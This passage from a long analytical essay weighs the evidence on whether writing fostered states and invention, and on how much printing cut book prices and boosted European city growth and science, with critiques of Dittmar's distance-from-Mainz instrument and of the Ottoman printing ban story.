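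In 2021, the political scientist David Stasavage reached a more favourable conclusion about writing. According to Benati and colleagues, he found that writing and land suitable for cereals had comparable effects on whether states existed, and that writing encouraged professional officials and formal taxation. Societies were more likely to have both writing and a state if they were closer to Sumer, Olmec Mesoamerica or Shang China, three places where people had invented writing independently.

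Distance plays much the same role here as distance from Mainz does in Dittmar's study of printing, and has the same weakness. Living near Sumer also meant living near old cities, trade routes and armies, any of which could have encouraged a state to form. In addition, most societies in Stasavage's sample were observed between 1800 and 1950 CE, thousands of years after the first states.

A state's ability to use writing also depended on how many people could read. Cheng, Stasavage and Wang (2023), in *The Written Word and the Development of the State*, note that the Chinese emperor reportedly had ten thousand court and capital officials in 1041, while the English Exchequer had forty salaried officials at Westminster as late as the fifteenth century. They attribute part of the difference to Buddhist monks, who developed woodblock printing to spread scripture, which also made it cheaper for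 others to study for the civil service examinations.

Prefectures that had more Buddhist monasteries under the Tang dynasty later had more printing centres, more government-supported schools and more successful candidates from families without a recent graduate. The link appears only where officials did not carry out Emperor Wuzong's persecution of Buddhism in the 840s. That pattern supports the argument, but the persecuted prefectures also had about twice as many people, and Cheng and colleagues call their results suggestive.

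### The Inka

The Inka governed a very large state in the Andes without a script that represented speech. Benati and colleagues cite them, along with the Asante of West Africa, as evidence that states can exist without writing. In the Seshat sample, the Inka heartland around Cuzco is the only region in the Americas to pass the Information Threshold. However, its records-to-size score in 1500 was −2.26, far below the average for polities of similar complexity.

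The Inka did keep records, on knotted cords called khipus. Kohler and colleagues count these as writing because they define writing as any system that represents information on a lasting medium. The archaeologist Steven Wernke, whose study they introduce, argues that Seshat underrates the khipu because its coding is based on signs that stand for speech sounds. Inka political organisation also made currency unnecessary, so its absence is not a sign of poor administration.

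Whether a large state needed writing thus depends on what counts as writing. The Inka had no texts that spelled out speech, but they kept durable records. They are better evidence about craft skill, because their masons and road builders did very sophisticated work without written manuals. It is harder to say how much theoretical knowledge khipus could have preserved, because scholars still disagree about whether khipus recorded anything beyond numbers and categories.

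### Administration is not invention

Government buildings, tax collection and territory are weak evidence of the rate of discovery. For example, a state may use writing to collect more grain without anyone finding a better way to grow it.

*Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010) records which technologies people used in 1000 BCE, around the year 0 and in 1500 CE, in the territories of more than 100 present-day countries. Its index gives equal weight to agriculture, transport, industry, military technology and communications. In the two earlier periods, communications means writing or another system of records.

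Early differences in technology tended to last, with a correlation of 0.69 between countries' scores in 1000 BCE and 1500 CE. Without further adjustment, a country with the highest possible score in 1000 BCE would be expected to score 0.78 higher in 1500 than a country with the lowest. Comparing only countries on the same continent cuts this difference to 0.24, which is still statistically significant. Comin and colleagues suggest that existing technologies make new ones cheaper to adopt. They found the same persistence within individual sectors after removing each country's overall level, which counts against good institutions or geography explaining all of it. However, they do not conclude that early technology caused later success.

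The data cannot show whether writing explains some of this persistence. The researchers do not estimate the effect of writing separately. More seriously, their source for 1000 BCE and the year 0 covers only prehistoric areas, so they assumed that any area with a written history had the highest level of technology. Places with written records therefore score well on the other technologies by assumption.

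The index also measures the diffusion of technologies, not their invention. Western Europe scores 0.94 in 1500 and China 0.88, although many technologies Europeans used, such as gunpowder, had come from elsewhere.

Ancient Greece is a counterexample to the idea that invention follows the growth of states. According to Kohler and colleagues, the historian Ian Morris found that the places where Greek polities grew most did not produce the most new science, philosophy or religion. Athens was small, but it was a major port in a dense network of cities. Morris adds that intellectual innovation often occurs at the edges of large polities, probably in part because governments have less control there. Counting the whole network as one society would make Greece fit the thresholds model better, but then contact between cities might explain effects that seemed to come from writing.

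### Did literacy change how people think?

Goody credited Greek achievements partly to the spread of reading. In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), he and the literary scholar Ian Watt argued that people without writing tend to adjust their account of the past to suit the present without noticing the change. For example, British officials in what is now northern Ghana recorded a tradition that the founder of the Gonja state had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of its divisions. About sixty years later, after two divisions had disappeared, people said he had five sons.

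A written text doesn't change, so readers can compare it with later accounts and find contradictions. Goody and Watt thought that an easy alphabet made this habit common among the Greeks, which helped them develop formal logic and critical history. If they were right, writing made people better at inventing and also gave them more knowledge to build on.

The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tested the effect of literacy on individuals among the Vai of Liberia and published their results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). The Vai have their own script, which people usually learned from friends or relatives and used for letters and personal records. Others learned Arabic for religious study or English at school, and many could not read at all. Scribner and Cole could therefore separate the effect of literacy from that of schooling, which is impossible where children learn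 to read at school.

People who could read only the Vai script showed no general advantage in abstract thinking or logical reasoning over people who could not read. They did better at tasks similar to the ways they used the script, such as giving clear instructions to someone who was not present, as a letter writer must. Schooling in English improved people's ability to explain their reasoning.

These findings are strong evidence against the claim that learning to read is enough to make people reason more abstractly. Kohler and colleagues mention recent neurological research that supports Goody's suggestion that literacy changes the brain, but such a change need not make anyone more inventive. Scribner and Cole's results are much weaker evidence against the argument about comparing texts, because Vai readers had letters and family records but no large body of earlier scholarship to check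 for contradictions.

Babylonian astronomers did have such records. In surviving tablets that run from 652 BCE to the first century BCE, they noted the positions of the Moon and planets, often night by night. Saturn repeats its pattern of appearances almost exactly after 59 years, and Jupiter after 71, so an astronomer could predict the coming year by looking up earlier observations. Few people live long enough to watch even one full cycle, and nobody could remember the observations in enough detail to check several. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe, whom Benati and colleagues quote, likewise credited writing with making possible "exact and predictive sciences".

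In the models of cumulative culture, the main benefit of accurate copying was preventing loss. In this case, writing also allowed astronomers to find regularities that no single generation could have observed. Writing may have been indispensable to this kind of discovery, but the surviving series of regular observations begins more than 2,600 years after the first tablets at Uruk.

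## How much cheaper did printing make books, and why did the results differ between regions?

In 1450, European scribes still copied texts by hand, as the scribes who preserved Babylonian observations had done. Printers removed most of that work. Estimates of how much cheaper copies became range from a factor of three to more than three hundred, mainly because researchers have measured different things over different periods.

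The lowest estimate, from Dittmar (2011), is that book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Evidence on prices before 1450 is thin. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, the economic historian Gregory Clark found only 32 English prices from before that date and could not adjust them properly for the size and quality of the manuscripts. English prices also seem to have dropped around 1350, perhaps because paper was replacing parchment, so whether printing broke with an existing trend depends on where the trend starts. For the Netherlands, Jan Luiten van Zanden's index shows a fivefold fall between the 1460s and 1485, but Dittmar (2019) points out in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* that van Zanden calculated those prices from input costs and an assumed formula.

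A preliminary 2019 draft by Dittmar uses prices from more than 1,600 book sales between 1460 and 1625. About half come from the records of Hernando Colón, a son of Christopher Columbus, who bought books of every kind in 41 cities and noted the price and the exchange rate. The price per page fell by 2.4 per cent a year, partly because of a shift towards cheaper kinds of book. After Dittmar adjusted for format, illustrations, binding, parchment and 37 subject categories, the fall was 1.7 per cent a year.

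A price that falls by 2.4 per cent a year drops by 70 per cent in fifty years, close to the earlier figure of two-thirds. Over 140 years it falls about thirtyfold, compared with elevenfold at 1.7 per cent a year. Book prices fell even further relative to wages. Two hundred pages cost an unskilled labourer close to 100 days' pay in the 1460s and less than one day's pay by 1600.

Prices fell slowly at first, which a steady annual rate doesn't show. Dondi (2020), in *From the Corpus Iuris to ‘psalterioli da puti’, on Parchment, Bound, Gilt*, shows that printed books in the 1460s were still as expensive as manuscripts. In 1461, Benedictine monks in Venice paid 18 ducats for a handbook on church services from a Mainz press. In the mid-1480s, the Venetian bookseller Francesco de Madiis sold a local edition for about two-fifths of a ducat, though it was on paper and the monks' copy was on parchment.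 The price of Cicero's letters fell from several hundred soldi in 1468 to 40 soldi, about a third of a ducat, in de Madiis's shop. Dondi links the decline to better distribution as well as growing production. In 1472, Italian printers had produced more books than they could sell because they did not yet have a trade network to reach customers they didn't know.

The highest estimate of the saving comes from a single printing job. In 1483 the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins for each gathering of sheets in a translation of Plato, and printed 1,025 copies. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein estimated that a scribe might have charged one florin to copy the same gathering once. The press therefore charged three times as much for 1,025 times as many copies, a 341-fold saving per copy. This figure compares two charges, one of them hypothetical, rather than hours of work. It also holds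 only if every copy sold. If only 100 had sold, the saving per copy sold would have been 33-fold.

Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023) compares time instead of money. It reports that three men in the 1470s could produce 300 copies of a book in three months, which would have taken a scribe three lifetimes. If a working lifetime is 40 years, printing reduced the labour by a factor of 160. The true figure must have varied with the book and the length of the run, but a reduction of a hundredfold or more is plausible.

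| Estimate | Period | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Dittmar (2011), European book prices | 1450–1500 | 3-fold |
| Van Zanden, Dutch price index | 1460s–1485 | 5-fold |
| Dittmar (2019), price per page of comparable books | 1460–1600 | 11-fold |
| Clark, English book prices relative to craftsmen's wages | First 200 years of printing | 20-fold |
| Dittmar (2019), price per page of all books | 1460–1600 | 30-fold |
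| Eisenstein, charge for copying one text | 1483 | 341-fold |

### Why prices fell less than copying labour

A 341-fold saving on copying can lead to only a threefold fall in the price of a book, because copying is just one part of the cost. According to Dittmar, the scribe's work typically made up about two-thirds of the cost of a manuscript. If printing had made that work free and changed no other cost, prices would have fallen by two-thirds, which is the fall Dittmar estimated for the first fifty years. The match is partly luck, because printers had new expenses, such as type and unsold stock, and saved money by using paper instead of parchment.

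Once copying was cheap, other costs dominated. According to Purple Motes' *Book prices in England about 1670*, paper was the largest single cost of producing a book in England, which imported nearly all its paper until about 1670. Buyers often paid extra for finishing work such as binding. De Madiis charged 40 soldi for Cicero's letters unbound and 70 soldi bound. Many early printed books also needed hand-finishing in red, which Harris (2020) includes among the neglected expenses in *Costs We Don't Think About*.

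The remaining costs also had to fall to turn a threefold decline into a thirtyfold one. Changes in format, materials and content explain about a third of the decline in Dittmar's data. Cheaper paper does not seem to explain the rest, because adjusting for its price left the trend almost unchanged. Competition probably contributed. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) reports Dittmar and Skipper Seabold's finding that prices plunged when printers competed for the market. Books therefore became cheap partly because of the new copying technique and partly because of how printers organised and sold their work.

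### More books, and different ones

Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, estimate that book production in western Europe grew by about 1 per cent a year between the sixth and the eighteenth century. They estimated manuscript production by scaling up a sample of surviving manuscripts to correct for poorly represented regions and periods. They estimated printed book production by counting new titles in library catalogues and multiplying by an assumed print run, which rises from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 in 1500 and 1,000 in 1800. On these estimates, western Europe produced about 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts it produced in the fourteenth century, as Our World in Data notes.

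AI Impacts used the series to examine whether printing changed how fast book production grew. The rolling 100-year total of books produced had been doubling every 104 years (about 0.7 per cent growth a year), but after 1500 it doubled every 43 years (about 1.6 per cent). The size of the change is uncertain because AI Impacts considers the manuscript figures very weak, as they depend on so many corrections.

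The jump at 1500 was as large as 180 years of growth at the earlier rate, but the same series has a similar jump, equal to 161 years of growth, at the year 900, long before any European press. Because the series has only one data point per century, we can't infer much from either jump about what happened in a particular decade. The faster growth after 1500 is better evidence of a lasting change.

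Printers also entered a market that was already expanding. Universities, monasteries and the growth of towns explain almost 60 per cent of the variation in medieval book production per person. Buringh and van Zanden argue that cheaper books then made literacy less costly and more worthwhile, which increased demand, and that larger sales let printers cut prices again. If so, the press caused part of the market's later growth only indirectly, by increasing the number of readers.

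In *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), the economic historian Qiyi Charlotte Zhao argues that printing changed the books themselves as well as making them cheaper. A scribe could work for one customer who had ordered the book, but a printer had to pay for typesetting and paper before selling anything, and needed many buyers to recover the money. On Zhao's account, this encouraged printers to make shorter, simpler books for poorer and less educated people. It also led them to offer different titles from their rivals and trade them widely, which gave readers more variety.

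The claim about trade is harder to reconcile with the Strasbourg reprints of Wittenberg books and with the evidence that competition cut prices. Perhaps printers copied the books most likely to sell and traded the rest. De Madiis's ledger strongly supports the claim about simpler books. It records the sale of about 25,000 copies in less than four years. Roughly one sale in six was for 10 soldi or less, and Dondi finds that customers consistently bought primers. Zhao suggests that printing's main economic contribution may have been to create popular demand for literacy.

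Some changes made knowledge easier to find and learn, not only cheaper to copy. Gutenberg's Bible kept the abbreviations that scribes had used to save time. Later printers spelled words out, which made reading easier and, according to Quillette, reduced the range of type they needed. Dittmar reports that the share of scientific books in languages other than Latin rose from 1 to 60 per cent.

Cheaper books did not necessarily give most people access to knowledge. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, Drimmer (2025), a historian of art and books, disputes the slogan in the title, which promoters of AI often use as a precedent. Drimmer argues that a press achieves nothing without paper, transport and people who can already read, and that no businessman would have financed one without an existing market. Drimmer also argues that selling more copies of a commodity is not democracy, and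 that printed words are not the same as knowledge, since people learn much of what they know in other ways and much of what printers sold was worthless.

The complaint about the word "democratized" is mostly about vocabulary. The point about existing readers is more substantial, and the medieval growth in book production supports it. Price also remained a barrier. *Print culture and economic constraints*, a statistical study of eighteenth-century Britain, concludes that most households still had difficulty buying printed works. This is compatible with Dondi's evidence, because a family that could afford a primer might never afford a treatise like Bélidor's on hydraulics. The price of treatises matters more for the spread of useful knowledge.

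### China, Korea and Japan

East Asian printers had several of Gutenberg's techniques centuries before him. Buddhist monks had developed woodblocks, and Chinese printers had movable type by about the eleventh century. But according to *The great divergence and the economics of printing* (Angeles, 2016), book production reached far higher levels in Europe.

In Angeles's economic model, the Chinese script can explain why printers used woodblocks but not why China produced fewer books, because woodblock printing was no more expensive. A European typesetter needed a few dozen different letters, whereas a Chinese one needed thousands of characters, and the model shows that woodblocks were a sensible choice for commercial printers with such a script. It also predicts movable type in specific circumstances, which closely match the cases in which Chinese printers used it. Dittmar cautions that Angeles's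 price comparison rests on a small number of prices from decades after printing had spread.

Japan provides further evidence that the older woodblock method had some advantages over movable type. Japanese printers took up movable type and abandoned it within fifty years. Kornicki (2025), in *Printing Technologies and Book Production in Seventeenth-Century Japan*, examines two popular medical texts that printers first set in type and later carved on blocks. Readers relied on glosses, which were much easier to add when carving a whole page, so the woodblock editions were easier for them to learn from.

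Korea is harder to explain by technique, because it had both metal type and an alphabet. Hippe (2015) asks why the combination did not lead to an economic breakthrough there. The alphabet is weaker evidence than it seems, since it dates only from the 1440s and scholars continued to write mainly in Chinese characters. But Korea had metal type for centuries without developing anything like the European book trade, so metal type cannot have been sufficient.

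Differences in the market may explain more. European printing was a profit-making business from the beginning, and printers could reuse their type for the next title, whereas a woodblock holds one page permanently. According to UCLA's course book on the history of the book, carving makes most sense for a stable text that people will reprint many times, such as a prayer. If Zhao is right that variety was an important part of printing's value in Europe, the two methods might have had different effects even if each copy cost the same. Testing this conjecture would require comparable counts of new titles. Lin (2013) stresses how much the economics of the two industries differed, but also finds similarities, including enthusiasm for printed books in education.

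### The Ottoman Empire

Ottoman rulers first explicitly permitted printing in Arabic script in 1727, almost three centuries after Gutenberg's invention. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) acknowledges that nobody has produced the decree for an earlier ban, though many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II banned such printing in 1485 and that his son renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to early modern Europe and treats it as a rumour that later historians presented as fact.

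Coşgel and colleagues still think there was some severe restriction. The order of 1727 describes printing as something that would be unveiled and not hidden again, and almost all earlier printed books in Arabic script in the empire were imports. Lack of skill cannot explain why so few were printed locally. Jewish immigrants had a press in Istanbul by 1493 and Armenians had one in the 1560s, both with official permission. Presses in Italy and Paris printed Arabic script, so the script was not an insurmountable obstacle either.

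Their explanation is that printing threatened the sultan's income. Religious scholars, the ulema, encouraged people to accept the sultan's right to rule and therefore to pay taxes. Their influence depended on teaching in person: a student read a text aloud to a teacher, who certified that the student understood it. Books that people could study alone would have weakened that position. The model expresses the ruler's revenue as

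β₀ × S₀ × θ × e^(γθ)

S₀ is the surplus society produces with existing methods, and β₀ sets the share the ruler can collect. θ measures how productively people may use the new technology, from 1 if the ruler suppresses it to a maximum if everyone may use it freely. γ is negative if the technology undermines the ruler's legitimacy. Suppose free use would double the surplus. If γ is above −0.5, the ruler gains most by allowing every use. Between −0.5 and −1, the ruler gains most by permitting only some uses. Below −1, the ruler prefers a ban, because the loss in tax compliance exceeds what the extra output brings in.

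This accounts for several facts. Sultans adopted firearms quickly because weapons strengthened their hold on taxpayers. They allowed Hebrew and Armenian presses, which posed little threat to Muslim scholars, and they could easily enforce a rule about typefaces. European rulers had come to rely less on the Church well before 1450, so they had less reason to stop printers. By the eighteenth century, local notables had become more important to the sultan's authority and the ulema less so. The argument's weakness is that nobody can measure γ. The model shows that a ban could have been in a sultan's interest, but with a suitable value of γ it would fit almost any policy.

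Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, challenges the view that the Ottoman clergy, the ulema, opposed printing. The religious ruling that authorised İbrahim Müteferrika's press in 1727 appointed three judges to check its books for mistakes. Senior ulema revived the business after Müteferrika's death in 1747, and a member of the ulema became the first director of the newly centralised press in 1831. Başaran traces the tensions that did arise to a desire for a larger role in printing. This is good evidence that the ulema were not permanently hostile to printing, but weaker evidence about their attitude in 1500, when they had a stronger monopoly to protect and no part in the business.

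Although the Ottoman state lifted official restrictions in 1727, Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire began in earnest only in the nineteenth century, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. This delay is the best available test of whether the restrictions were the main obstacle, and it suggests that they were not and that demand was low. Historians usually put Ottoman literacy at 2 to 3 per cent even around 1800, compared with 10 to 30 per cent in sixteenth-century western Europe, although Coşgel and colleagues note that some of the gap may result from Europe's earlier printing.

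Lower wages probably reduced the demand for printing in two ways. Coşgel and colleagues point out that poorer customers could spend less on books. Low pay would also have made scribes cheaper to hire, so a press would have saved less by replacing them. Comparing manuscript prices from Istanbul with Dittmar's European series would show how much this mattered.

But the permission Müteferrika received in 1727 was not a full test of demand, because it excluded the religious books most likely to sell, including Islamic law, commentary on the Qur'an, the sayings of the Prophet and theology. In Europe, Bibles had found a huge market despite low literacy, and psalters had been among the cheap books that Venetians bought in the 1480s.

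## Did printing make European cities and science grow faster?

European printers faced almost none of the restrictions that Ottoman printers did. Guild rules did not cover printing, and at first neither princes nor the Church hindered it. By 1500 printers had set up presses in 205 of the 1,811 European cities that Dittmar counts. If cheaper books made people more prosperous, cities with a press should have grown faster after 1500 than similar cities without one.

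### Cities with and without a press

Dittmar measures growth in log points, which are close to percentages when small but not when large. Growth of 0.19 log points is 21 per cent, and growth of 0.58 is 79 per cent. Between 1500 and 1600, cities with an early press grew by 0.27 log points on average and the rest by 0.07.

This raw gap of 0.20 varied a lot between countries. It was 0.51 in Spain but only 0.04 in Germany, and Dutch cities with a press grew more slowly than those without one. The cities with and without a press also differed in size. Only 30 per cent of the cities with population records got a press, but they housed 58 per cent of the townspeople, and large cities tended to grow more slowly than small ones.

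Dittmar therefore adjusts for population, country, universities, ports, rivers, Roman origins, security of property and whether a city was a capital. After these adjustments, cities with an early press grew by 0.19 log points more than cities without one between 1500 and 1600. In the previous century their advantage was 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. If printers had picked cities that were already growing faster, the advantage should have appeared in that earlier century.

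Chance also influenced where printers settled. Many wandered until they found someone to finance them, since a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. In 1500, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press.

To estimate how much of Europe's urban growth came from printing, Dittmar multiplies 0.19 log points by the share of cities with a press, 135 out of 495. The result is about 0.05 log points, or 18 per cent of average city growth by Dittmar's figures. Dittmar assumes that printing cities did not draw people away from other cities, and offers evidence for this in an appendix. But towns grew by attracting migrants, so part of the 18 per cent is probably growth that other towns lost.

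The printing cities' adjusted advantage kept rising, to 0.26 log points by 1700 and 0.30 by 1800, although their raw advantage had shrunk to 0.07 by 1800. Nearly two-thirds of the adjusted 1800 figure had appeared in the first century. This roughly fits a level effect, although the three adjusted estimates come from slightly different sets of cities.

### The secret from Mainz

Dittmar uses distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable to account for advantages missing from the records. This approach relies on how printers learned their trade.

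Metal type had to be hard but not brittle and keep its shape as it cooled. This took a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept secret. When one of Gutenberg's partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to take the press apart before the heirs could get hold of it. Almost all the men who founded presses before 1500 were Germans, and most had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices. Distance from Mainz affected where printing spread because travel was expensive and a printer who had found a profitable town had little reason to move on.

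The calculation has three steps:

1. Doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowers its chance of having a press by 1500 by about four percentage points.
2. Doubling the distance also lowers its growth between 1500 and 1600 by about 0.02 log points.
3. If distance affected growth only through printing, a four-point lower chance of a press must have cost the city that 0.02. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of a press, which is 0.58 log points before rounding.

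On this estimate, printing accounts for 68 per cent of city growth in the sixteenth century. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from almost nothing to 1.15 log points. Its t statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 2.03, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance of about 1.96. The instrument therefore provides evidence that presses helped cities grow, but little evidence of how much.

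Dittmar's abstract puts the result differently, stating that printing cities grew "60% faster than otherwise similar cities". The article does not derive this figure. In a column for VoxEU, Dittmar gives 60 percentage points as the advantage estimated with the instrument, so the headline is probably a version of the 0.58. Readers could easily take it to mean something else. Suppose that a city of 10,000 people would have reached 12,500 by 1600 without a press:

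| Effect of the press | Population in 1600 |
|---|---|
| None | 12,500 |
| Growth of 40% instead of 25%, literally "60% faster" | 14,000 |
| 0.19 log points (adjusted comparison) | 15,100 |
| 0.58 log points (Mainz instrument) | 22,300 |

### Is distance from Mainz a good instrument?

Dittmar repeated the calculation with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none of them produced a significant effect. This is only partly reassuring. The estimate for Paris is an absurd −14.25 log points, probably because distance from Paris hardly predicts which cities had a press. The estimate for Venice is more awkward, because its value of 0.08 and t statistic of 0.55 imply a smaller margin of error than the one for Mainz and leave little room for an effect as large as 0.58. Distance from Venice may have affected growth in other ways, such as through trade, but so may distance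 from Mainz.

The most thorough criticism is Zhao's *Rethinking “Distance From”* (2023). Neighbouring places resemble each other, so anything that changes gradually across a map will be correlated with distance from almost any point. In Zhao's simulations, an outcome depends entirely on distance from one randomly chosen place, yet distance from a second, irrelevant place is statistically significant 94 per cent of the time. The rate would be lower with real data, because the simulated outcomes contain no random variation.

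Zhao also re-ran an earlier study in which German cities closer to Wittenberg, where Luther taught, were more likely to become Protestant. Zhao replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places and got a significant result for 24 of them. Cities closer to Rome also seemed more likely to become Protestant, though closeness to Rome is not a plausible cause.

Zhao did not repeat these tests on Dittmar's city data, and Dittmar's own five alternatives produced no such false positives. But a t statistic of 2.03 is barely significant at the conventional 5% level, and Dittmar's standard errors allow for correlation between cities in the same country but not between neighbours across a border. Another of Zhao's objections applies directly to Dittmar's estimate, which adjusts for latitude and longitude even though these already determine a city's distance from Mainz. The estimate therefore depends on the exact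 mathematical form that Dittmar chose for the relationship.

Historians have also questioned how tightly Mainz controlled the technique. According to Zhao, more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries had presses by 1480, so a town that wanted a printer in the 1490s could usually find one much nearer than Mainz. Needham and White, in *Beyond Mainz*, have difficulty connecting a large group of early Dutch editions, perhaps printed in Utrecht, to Mainz.

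Towns with skilled metalworkers may have been more likely both to adopt printing and to prosper. In *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021) argue that the skills needed to make and repair mechanical clocks were also useful for running a press, and show that the two technologies spread to many of the same places. But Dittmar found that, among German-speaking cities, presses were no more common near metalworking districts.

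Dittmar has a better answer to the worry that the instrument reflects the effects of the Reformation. The presses in the study predate Luther's protest of 1517, and adding distance from Wittenberg to the analysis does not change the relationships between distance from Mainz, presses and growth. Presses could still have helped cities by way of the Reformation, but Dittmar cites a study by the economist Davide Cantoni which found that Protestant cities in Germany did not grow faster than Catholic ones.

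The adjusted comparison's estimate of 0.19 is safer because it does not depend on the instrument, though it may still include the effects of unrecorded advantages.

### Ports and merchants' manuals

Dittmar also followed 202 cities from 1300 to 1800 and estimated how much faster the printing cities grew in each century, compared with their growth between 1300 and 1400. Separating ports from inland cities changes the picture completely:

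| Advantage of printing cities, in log points | All cities | Ports | Inland cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 0.09 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| 1500–1600 | **0.34** | **1.39** | 0.10 |
| 1600–1700 | 0.13 | **0.73** | −0.01 |
| 1700–1800 | 0.19 | **0.84** | 0.00 |

Only the figures in bold are statistically significant. Inland, where most of the presses were, the advantage was small and could be due to chance. Among ports it was 1.39 log points, a fourfold difference within a century.

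Printing alone seems unlikely to have caused that. Only 16 of the ports had an early press. The baseline is also the century of the Black Death, and if those 16 ports suffered unusually badly, all their later figures will be too high. However, printers did not favour ports, which were slightly less likely than other cities to get a press. The result also holds when Dittmar leaves out English cities, so London's rise alone does not explain it.

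Dittmar's explanation is that ports had the most to gain from what merchants learned from printed books. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was written for young people going into trade. Luca Pacioli published the first description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494, and by 1550 printers had issued hundreds of manuals on exchange rates, interest and the division of profits.

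Books were hard enough to transport that some cities benefited more than others. The share of a city's early editions that ended up in the Bavarian state collection in Munich falls steeply with the city's distance from Munich. Thomas Platter, who later became a printer, remembered a school in the early 1500s where nine teachers lectured at once in the same room and nobody had a printed book, so pupils took everything down from dictation. Scholars, merchants and craftsmen also met in printers' workshops.

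In their preliminary paper *New Media and Market Structure*, Dittmar and Seabold (2017) tested this explanation with records of more than 295,000 publications. They found that cities that printed more merchants' manuals grew faster between 1500 and 1600, but found no reliable link between growth and any other kind of printing.

A growing city might buy more manuals, so Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers as a natural experiment. Most cities had only a few printing firms, which often agreed not to compete. When an active printer died, the agreements tended to break down and new firms moved in. Deaths of printers who specialised in manuals led to more manuals and faster city growth, while deaths of other printers had no effect on growth. In Germany, people who were in their late teens or early adulthood at the time were also more likely to become notable in middle-class occupations,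 though not in the Church or the nobility.

This is better evidence of causation than distance from Mainz, because the timing of printers' deaths did not depend on the local economy. However, outside the German-speaking cities, Dittmar and Seabold could identify a printer's death only if the firm survived it.

The experiment also shows that competition between printers mattered, not just having a press. Dittmar and Seabold report in their summary for the LSE that one additional printing firm cut local book prices by 25 per cent. Protestant ideas also spread further in cities where several printers had been competing just before 1517.

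If the benefit came through merchants' manuals, most printed books contributed little to it. Hugh-Jones and Tvede (2022) point out in *Technology of Cultural Transmission I* that a large proportion of early books were religious, which is hard to explain if printing mattered mainly for technical knowledge. The manuals are also evidence that printing spread existing knowledge rather than leading to inventions, because merchants in northern Italy had been using the new accounting and payment methods since the 1300s and printers helped spread them to the rest of Europe.

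### Professors' pay and the growth of science

City populations are very weak evidence about scientific discovery. Dittmar addressed this problem in the 2019 draft that also contains the book prices. No later version of the draft seems to have appeared.

Authors earned little from scientific books, because rival printers copied them freely. But they could become famous and use that fame to get a better job. Galileo hurried his first telescope observations into print in 1610, explaining in a letter that someone else might make the same discovery first. He then left his chair at Padua to become mathematician to the rulers of Florence. If printing increased the rewards for science in this way, the effect should appear in salaries.

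Dittmar collected pay records from seven Italian universities between 1400 and 1599. One chart uses 8,357 observations, each one professor's salary for one year, and the main statistical analysis uses 7,015. Between 1450 and 1474, the median professor earned slightly less than a skilled building worker. Printers reached most of these cities around 1470. By the second quarter of the sixteenth century, the median professor earned twice as much as such a worker, while the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers had hardly changed.

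Professors of science, including medicine, gained most. Their median pay doubled from 1.23 to 2.46 times a skilled worker's wage, while pay in other subjects rose from 0.89 to 1.46. Dittmar compares professors at the same university in the same period, allowing for differences between faculties, and finds an extra rise of about 30 per cent for science in the first quarter-century of printing. There was no such trend before printing. Salaries had been shifting towards the humanists, who taught rhetoric, poetry and classical languages, but that shift then reversed.

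The universities also taught more science. Its share of courses had been declining before printing but rose from the late 1400s. If demand had stayed the same, the extra teaching should have lowered science professors' pay, so demand must have risen.

Professors' pay fits the same explanation. In Italy a professor's pay nearly doubled after one more scientific or mathematical publication, while at three German-speaking universities it rose by about a quarter. These figures come from the few professors who published while their salaries were on record, and Dittmar warns against treating them as purely causal.

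The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Presses reached Rome in 1467, Bologna and Florence in 1471 and Padua in 1472, so no Italian university went without one for long enough to show what would have happened without printing. Anything else that favoured science after 1470 would produce the same pattern. For example, rulers wanted mathematicians to work on artillery and fortifications, especially after France invaded Italy in 1494. Dittmar replies that science salaries rose too early for the Reformation or the discovery of America to explain them. The early timing also counts against the French invasion as an explanation, but not against a slower change in what rulers and students wanted.

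Higher pay doesn't necessarily mean more discovery either, since a university might pay a famous astronomer well for teaching old astronomy. The draft's closest measure of discovery is a German handbook from 1908, which lists 1,323 major innovations and discoveries between 1200 and 1650. These were rare and showed no upward trend before 1450, then increased steadily. Dittmar acknowledges that printing may have accelerated discovery or only improved the records of it.

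After 1450, scientists were more likely to appear in cities with a university or a royal court, and in regions divided among many small states. None of these had made a clear difference before. Dittmar concludes that printing worked through existing institutions. DeLong's *On the Birth of Science as We Know It* (2026) likewise treats printing as one of five forces that strengthened one another. The other four are rivalry between elites, the use of craft instruments, a religious climate that often favoured inquiry, and institutions that helped people settle what to believe. If they are right, there may be no definite answer to how much of the growth of science was due to printing alone.

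### Famous scientists and artists

Jara-Figueroa and colleagues find a similar break in biographies of famous people. For about 1,500 years, the number of people born each year who are still famous stayed roughly constant relative to world population, then rose by more than half at about the time printing arrived. Political and religious leaders showed no such break.

Early printing cities also produced more famous scientists and artists, but not significantly more political leaders, when distance from Mainz is used as the instrument. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that printing created a new cultural elite, but the true effects on scientists and political leaders could easily be equal. The estimates are 0.22 for scientists and 0.13 for political leaders, each with a standard error of at least 0.04.

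Among cities that adopted printing, each year of delay in the first printed book is associated with a delay of about 13 years in the birth of the first famous scientist when the Mainz instrument is used, and about five years without it. The larger figure is hard to interpret as a real effect on talent. All the objections to the instrument apply here too, and the only city characteristic these estimates control for is population.

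### Did printing make texts reliable?

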